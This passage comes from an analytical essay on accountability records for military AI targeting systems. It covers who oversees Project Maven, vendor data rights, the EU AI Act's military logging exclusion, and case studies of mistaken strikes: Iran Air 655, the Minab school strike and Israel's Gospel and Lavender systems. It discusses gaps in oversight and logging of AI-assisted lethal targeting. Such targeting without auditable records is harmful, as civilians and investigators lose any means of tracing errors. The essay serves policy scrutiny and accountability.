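The claim about civilian harm is harder to confirm. Toh and Ayoub write that the administration has curtailed work across the Pentagon to reduce such harm, but there seems to be no public order that gives numbers, as the testing memorandum does. Congress created the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by statute, so a secretary can shrink it but needs Congress to abolish it. The wider cuts are well documented. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, the department eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and the GAO found that it had no plan to review the effects. Nobody outside the department can therefore say how many of those positions involved checking records.

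The Responsible AI Division might have filled some of the gap left by the test office. War on the Rocks reports that the division had begun to develop clearer testing processes when it lost staff to the government's resignation programme and a return-to-office order.

### Who runs Maven

Maven shows how hard it can be to find the person in charge of a system's records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of the programme in 2023. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a letter of 9 March 2026 in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to move oversight of Maven to the CDAO within 30 days. He also gave the Army responsibility for future contracting with Palantir, which built the platform, and made Maven a program of record, meaning a long-term programme with its own funding.

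The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Its head, Cameron Stanley, reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In a release reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026), the department says that the office "supports" Maven and that existing programmes will continue without interruption.

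It is less clear who directs Maven from day to day. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Colonel Molly Solsbury is no longer programme director. Her appointment became public in August. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who holds the post now. The office's website used to describe the office's structure but now names only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes.

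An investigator with questions about a Maven recommendation has at least four places to ask. The Super Intelligence Office oversees the platform, the Army negotiates what Palantir must deliver, Palantir knows how the software works, and the unit that used it may have the only record of what was on the officer's screen. Neither the reported parts of Feinberg's letter nor the November release assigns anyone the job of keeping or checking Maven's logs. The department may have done so in a classified document, but in that case the relatives of people killed in a strike cannot find out whom to ask.

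The checking would not be very independent even if every post were filled. The Responsible AI Division belongs to the office that runs Maven, and Congressional Research Service (2026) says that office is responsible for accelerating AI adoption. Stanley used to lead Project Maven. A small team that reports to the head of the programme will find it awkward to say that the programme's logs are worthless. None of this suggests bad faith, and people who know a system well are often the best at finding its faults.

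Independent checking also becomes more important as Maven spreads. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A log entry that omits the purpose of a query is therefore a bigger problem than it was when everyone used the system for the same thing.

### What secrecy hides

The records are hard for outsiders to check because the military classifies its inventories of AI systems. Even the public counts differ. KJZZ reports more than 300 projects under development, while Toh and Ayoub cite a report that unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 in 2023. The two figures probably count different things, but outsiders can't confirm that.

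Some audits are possible despite secrecy, because GAO staff and the Pentagon's inspector general can hold clearances, read classified files, and publish a conclusion without the details. An inspector could also hold the digests described earlier. But the cleared auditors have no standing duty to check the records. The GAO usually examines what Congress asks it to, and a survey of officials records what they say about their projects without testing it by opening the logs and rerunning a frame.

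President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which President Trump has since replaced, had the same weakness. Toh and Ayoub point out that it required agencies to keep a list of high-impact uses but did not require them to show it to Congress. An agency's own AI chief could also waive the safeguards for a year and renew the waiver indefinitely.

### What contractors keep

Contracts can deny even the Pentagon's own staff access to information about the systems they buy. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked vendors to fill in worksheets on topics including how they tested their systems and prevented tampering. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit's review a year later found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff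 and tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025.

This is partly due to the law on data rights. The Pentagon usually gets broad rights to use and share software it pays a company to develop, but when it buys a commercial product, it normally gets the same sort of licence as any other customer. If the army bought the truck model as a commercial product, it could run the model but might have no right to see the training data or to give the model to an outside expert after the strike.

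The army can negotiate for more access, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Afterwards the vendor can set a price for access or refuse it. Airforce Technology's *US DoD must have guidance for AI acquisition process* notes that the department's own buying resources stress intellectual property and data rights.

Current policy reduces that leverage. Hegseth has told software buyers to default to two fast purchasing methods. One treats the purchase as commercial. The other, an "other transaction", is exempt from many of the usual disclosure rules and gives companies more freedom to keep their intellectual property. Spending through other transactions rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. They also report that the department has bought Maven licences under the exemption for commercial items, although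 few commercial customers need software for choosing targets.

If officials forget to buy access to old model versions for one programme, those running the next might at least learn from the mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO recommended that federal agencies collect such lessons and apply them to later purchases.

### Whether a supplier can see how its model is used

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can usually see what customers ask it, within the limits of its contracts. If the model runs on a classified network with no internet connection, the company, which knows the model best, learns only what the government or the contractor that runs the platform chooses to tell it about how the model is used.

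A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, was partly about this. The Pentagon had certified Claude for classified systems, and Reuters reported that Maven used it. Toh and Ayoub write that, after reports that American forces had used Claude in the attack on Venezuela, the two sides clashed over whether Anthropic could forbid its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for operating autonomous weapons. By March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

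Anthropic wanted limits on use, but a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product can't tell whether the customer respects those limits. The Pentagon wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon's supporters can also argue that elected governments should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that letting a private firm watch classified targeting would create its own security risk.

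Traceability does not require resolving this argument. The government can keep the inputs on its own network, and the contract can specify who preserves the old versions of the model, so the supplier never has to read a prompt. Even a supplier that could read the prompts would not be a good substitute for an auditor, because it has a product to sell and may share the blame for a mistake.

### Europe's logging duty stops at the barracks

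Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that they automatically record events throughout their life. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

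The provider and the user must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and public authorities can demand the provider's logs. Six months is short for a war, since an army that followed the minimum could lawfully delete the records of every case that a surprise reconstruction test would cover.

The EU AI Act's logging requirements do not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Article 2). If a company sells the same vehicle-recognition model to a border police force and an army, the police may have to log each use, but the army will not. The exclusion ends if the army lends its system to the police for civilian work.

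The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that international law is the more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. That may be true, but the laws of war contain no equivalent of Article 12, and the UN talks have not produced one. European governments have therefore required better automatic records from some recruitment software than from systems that recommend targets.

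National rules can fill the gap. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that people in the ministry must follow, whereas the American tenets are only guidance. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so each system should have a named person who answers for it. Outsiders gain less because the directive is internal, and a family in another country can't enforce it. Still, a British investigator could start from a rule and a named officer, while the Pentagon will not currently confirm who directs Maven.

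### Whether records delay useful systems

Hegseth opposes more procedure because he thinks delay is dangerous. In January he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of deterrence against China, though his company profits when the military buys faster. People with nothing to sell also complain about delay. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists bureaucratic processes and testing requirements among eight bottlenecks for autonomous drones.

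Delay can also kill civilians. In the earlier example, crews made 80 mistaken attacks in every 1,000 and the drone made 30. If the army carries out 100 attacks a month, each month that paperwork delays the drone results in five extra mistaken attacks, and a six-month review results in 30.

But the army knows the figure of 30 only if somebody has tested the drone and recorded the results. If the real figure in this region is 130, each month in the field leads to five extra mistaken attacks, and without records from use nobody may notice for a long time. The argument for speed is strongest for systems that people have already tested well, which also have the least paperwork left to do.

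Skipping the early work can also be slow and expensive. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. By the time a congressman disclosed in 2023 that most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment, the programme had cost about $1.5 billion. The Army later handed it to another company. Toh and Ayoub cite the programme to argue for testing, but it is a single example chosen because it went wrong, and programmes that skipped the same steps and turned out fine don't get written up.

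The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* criticizes the Pentagon's reforms for rolling back both cost disclosures and tests. The logs that investigators need after a strike are less of a burden because software can keep them. Once engineers have built it, a drone automatically saves the frame and the model's digest, and sending one digest an hour to an inspector causes no delay. Most of the time in acquisition goes into reviews, approvals and documents that people write by hand. Hegseth could abolish half of the review committees and still require every targeting system to keep a record of its inputs and versions.

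Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology goes further, telling Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. That is slightly overstated, since some safeguards do take time and protect only civilians. But the desire for speed doesn't explain the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division. Salaries for the seven vacant jobs would be tiny compared with a Maven contract with a ceiling of $1.3 billion, and the four parts of the department that were held up while the council wasn't meeting were also trying to field AI.

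## What records have delivered after mistaken strikes

Some military systems record a great deal despite weak rules. After a mistaken strike, it matters what the system recorded, who could see the records, what they established, and what consequences followed. The answers are very different for an airliner that the US Navy shot down in 1988, a school that American missiles hit in 2026, and two AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza.

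### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's track second by second and every button the operators pressed. The Navy had the tapes hand-carried to a laboratory in Virginia, with a documented chain of custody. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered.

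| | Crew's report after the shootdown | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near the time of firing | 7,800 feet | About 12,950 feet |
| Direction | Descending | Climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder code | One that Iranian F-14s used | One of the kind that civil aircraft use |

No other ship had tapes, but sailors on the nearby USS Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing.

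The tapes even showed where one of the errors came from. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. The military code was harder to explain. The operator who reported it had left his equipment set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because the main system never registered the code.

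They also couldn't establish why a petty officer had called out a falling altitude when his own screen showed a rising one. He may have misread the range as the altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. The tapes accounted for the machine quite well and recorded what was on his screen, but they didn't record how he interpreted it.

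Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Captain Will Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its large screens could not show altitude. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and depended on what his officers told him. One of them called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

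The Pentagon released a version of the report 47 days after the shootdown, with names, rules of engagement and some intelligence removed. The report corrected the Pentagon's first account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry found that the plane was climbing inside the corridor.

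But the released report did not say that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters. Newsweek and ABC News reported this in 1992, and Crowe then acknowledged it. The Navy knew where its ship was, but for four years the public account of the ship's position was misleading, although the account of the airliner's position was accurate.

### The letter of censure

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, accepted nearly all of the report but sent a "non-punitive" letter of censure, the mildest sort of rebuke, to the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. This officer had passed on reports that the aircraft was descending but had not looked at the console in front of him, which showed it climbing.

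Crowe recommended cancelling even this letter, the only sanction anyone had imposed, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that Crist should withdraw it. Crowe didn't think the officer was culpable. He also argued that such a letter is supposed to be private and not affect an officer's career, which was hardly possible after so much publicity.

The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci promised changes to the ships' displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The United States later agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his period in command.

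More records would probably not have changed any of this. Carlucci and Crowe knew that the crew had been wrong about the altitude, and excused the mistake because the crew was in a gunfight and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. They were arguably too lenient with the adviser, who only needed to glance at a screen, but that is a disagreement about the standard of care. Kroll complained that software had no such standard, and the one applied to officers was apparently rather loose.

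### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Some Iranian counts are higher. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) noted in March that the US government had not confirmed any figure.

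The Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the Minab school strike. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) relayed a New York Times story about a preliminary finding that Centcom had drawn up the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. ARY News also wrote that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but in September Bloomberg reported that the United States still had not done so publicly.

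Bloomberg's sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stands on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances, apparently finished by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school was still labeled a Revolutionary Guard facility.

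So a record that might have saved the school had existed for years, where the people choosing targets were unlikely to see it. Singh and colleagues' proposal for following data between systems is meant to close this kind of gap. Other protections failed too. Centcom struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less time for checking. After staff cuts, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. The officials said such a review had become routine but wasn't mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

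### Whether AI had a part

Centcom's commander and a spokesman have said that Centcom uses a variety of AI tools, but neither named Maven. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her reporting identified the system as Maven and found that it was running both image recognition and Claude. She cautioned that hitting a thousand targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

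*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) goes further, citing The Washington Post to say that Centcom used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That claim concerns the campaign as a whole, and there is less evidence about the strike on the school.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Centcom used AI tools against Iran | Statements by Centcom | Official |
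| The tools included Maven and Claude | Manson; The Washington Post | Reported by journalists |
| The school was among the potential targets in Maven and came out as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed officials in the inquiry | Leaked |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven's AI | The same officials | Leaked |
| Claude helped to select or rank the school | None of these accounts | Not established |

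According to the officials, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

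If both accounts are true, no one was checking, because the staff thought the software was doing it and the supplier thought the staff were. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible, though it might not have caught this error.

Even an accurate explanation would have left the school on the list. If Maven had shown that it recommended the site because the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, the officer reading this would have had a good military reason to strike. A record of when somebody had last checked the listing, and against which image, would have been more useful. On the published evidence, Minab was mainly a failure of provenance. That judgement would change if the records showed that a language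 model had left a warning out of its summary of the site's file, or had ranked the site highly for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions as the time to intervene shrinks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is a reasonable worry about systems like Maven, but it isn't evidence of Maven's role in the school strike.

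### Waiting for the Minab report

In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would investigate the strike, and said of the truth, "we'll share it when we have it". The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

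In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still under way. By 4 December, 279 days after the strike, there was no sign of a release.

It is a bit unfair to compare the Minab investigation with the Vincennes report, which took 47 days. Fogarty had one ship and one set of tapes to examine, while the Minab investigators had to follow data through several organisations. That difference can excuse a slow investigation, but not withholding a finished one.

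On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. It said the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". This is one reading of the duty of verification, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

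Satellite images can show that a school was visible to anyone who looked, but outsiders can't learn from them who did look or what Maven displayed. None of these accounts mentions consequences for any individual.

### Gospel and Lavender

There is less agreement about what Israel's systems are. The main accounts are by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. His first article, *A mass assassination factory* (2023), describes Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. *Lavender* (2024) describes a system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

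The two sides agree that Gospel exists. In 2023 the Israeli military described it on its website as a system that produces recommendations for an analyst, which are meant to match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that it had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

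Lavender is much more disputed. Abraham's sources said that at its peak the system had marked about 37,000 Palestinians. They said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and mostly checked that the person was a man. According to the sources, the army approved this use after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

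The military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but not entirely about the review. The officers describe what they did, which can differ from the rule in the military's statement. An army can require an independent examination, and an officer on a night shift can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The officers may also be describing a particular unit in particular weeks, and six people's accounts can't establish how common this practice was.

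If the sample check happened as described, the army's own figures would be alarming. If it covered 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14% by the Wilson method, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. This estimate assumes that the sample came from the same list and that the checkers knew the truth about each name. They may only have compared Lavender's output with other intelligence files, which could contain the same mistakes.

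### Which records could settle it

If the army's software records when officers opened and approved each file, the army could use those times to settle the argument over how long they spent on each name. Duty rosters would also help, by showing how many hours officers had available. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take almost 6,200 hours. If the unit never had that many hours available, officers can't have spent ten minutes on every name.

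An investigator could find out what Lavender was for by tracing a hundred randomly chosen attacks on people back through their files. If most files began with a flag from Lavender and contained little else, calling it a database would be misleading. If most contained weeks of earlier work by analysts, Abraham's sources were probably describing an exception.

These records still wouldn't show that anybody deliberated. In the hypothetical log for the second truck, the officer approved the strike 31 seconds after the model's score. That may be enough time if colleagues have spent all day on the same person, and a longer gap could mean only that the officer left the file open without reading it. Better evidence would include which other sources reviewers opened and, if errors had been planted to test them, how many they caught. But this evidence would show how a unit behaves, and couldn't prove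 what an individual officer was thinking about a particular person.

The Israeli military hasn't published such records, so outsiders depend on officers willing to talk and on a spokesman. There is no public sign that anyone has faced consequences over how the army used either system.

### When findings lead to punishment

Armies do sometimes act on records. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Four days later, the Israeli military dismissed two officers and reprimanded others, having found that the attack broke its operating procedures. Centcom's inquiry into the American strike on the Kunduz hospital found breaches of the rules of engagement. In April 2016, Centcom announced that 16 people had received administrative penalties, but nobody faced criminal charges.

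In both cases, investigators found that somebody had broken rules. On the Vincennes, investigators found mistakes but concluded that Rogers had acted within the rules. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence, and foreign governments also put Israel under heavy pressure after the aid workers' deaths. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a disciplinary authority needs a standard to judge the record against.

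This is a problem for anyone who relies on logs to restrain the use of AI. If an army's rules let an officer approve a recommendation after 20 seconds, a perfect log showing that she did so is evidence in her favour. At Minab, the review by civilian-harm staff was customary but optional, so a record showing that nobody carried it out may not help to discipline anyone. A rule requiring somebody to check a site against an image less than a year old would have given investigators a clear breach to look for.

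### The case for secrecy, and for cleared investigators

Armed forces have serious reasons to withhold some of this material. A targeting file may reveal an informant, show which phones an agency can intercept, or contain intelligence that belongs to an ally. An enemy who learns what a model fails to detect can use that knowledge to hide. Publishing names exposes officers and their families to revenge, and witnesses may speak less frankly if they expect their statements to be published.

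Militaries can protect sensitive information without withholding the whole record. The US released the Vincennes report with the timeline intact and the rules of engagement deleted while American ships were still in the Gulf. Centcom published a redacted version of the Kunduz inquiry less than seven months after the strike, while the war in Afghanistan continued. Commercial satellites have already photographed the school at Minab, so Iran would learn very little from the date of the image that the targeting staff used.

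Secrecy also protects institutions from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it is serving. After Iran's drone attack of 1 March killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, the Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect them. The Associated Press obtained the unreleased review, and *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that it contains sworn statements from soldiers who said the Army had denied them counter-drone equipment and overhead cover. Although this was not a mistaken American strike, it gives a reason for suspicion, because outsiders who saw only the Army's conclusion could not have known that its own review contained evidence against it.

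An outside investigator with a security clearance could read such a file in full and publish the findings it supports, as GAO staff can already do with classified programmes. Investigators can be more or less independent. Fogarty was on Centcom's staff when he investigated a Centcom ship. The general investigating the Minab strike is more independent because he comes from outside the command, but Centcom appointed him and the Pentagon decides when to release his report.

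An investigator's access to records matters as much as her independence. After the World Central Kitchen attack killed an Australian citizen, Australia sent Mark Binskin, a retired head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's response. Israel showed him the drone footage, but reportedly without the sound, so he couldn't hear what the operators said about the vehicles. An investigator needs the right to choose which records to see and, where software played a part, to have it rerun. The public would still have to trust her account of anything she can't publish.

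### What disclosure would settle

| Open question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| When did anyone last check the Minab site's listing? | The database entry, with its history of changes |
| Did the analyst's 2019 remarks reach the targeting staff? | The access log of the system that held them |
| Did Maven or Claude move the school up the list? | Their inputs and outputs for the site, and a rerun without the model |
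| Who approved the target, and what had they seen? | The approvals, with the saved screens |
| How long did Israeli officers review each name? | Opening and approval times, with duty rosters |
| Did Lavender's marks lead directly to attacks? | The files for a random sample of attacks |

The Pentagon could answer the first two questions publicly in a page. The third is harder because Centcom may not have saved what the language model received that day, and the version it used may no longer be available to run. If the records don't exist, a statement saying so would still be useful, because it would end the argument about what they contain.

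The House defence policy bill would give the Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release, according to The Straits Times. Negotiators were still reconciling the two bills in October. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and it was still calling the investigation ongoing months after officials said it was nearly done. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.
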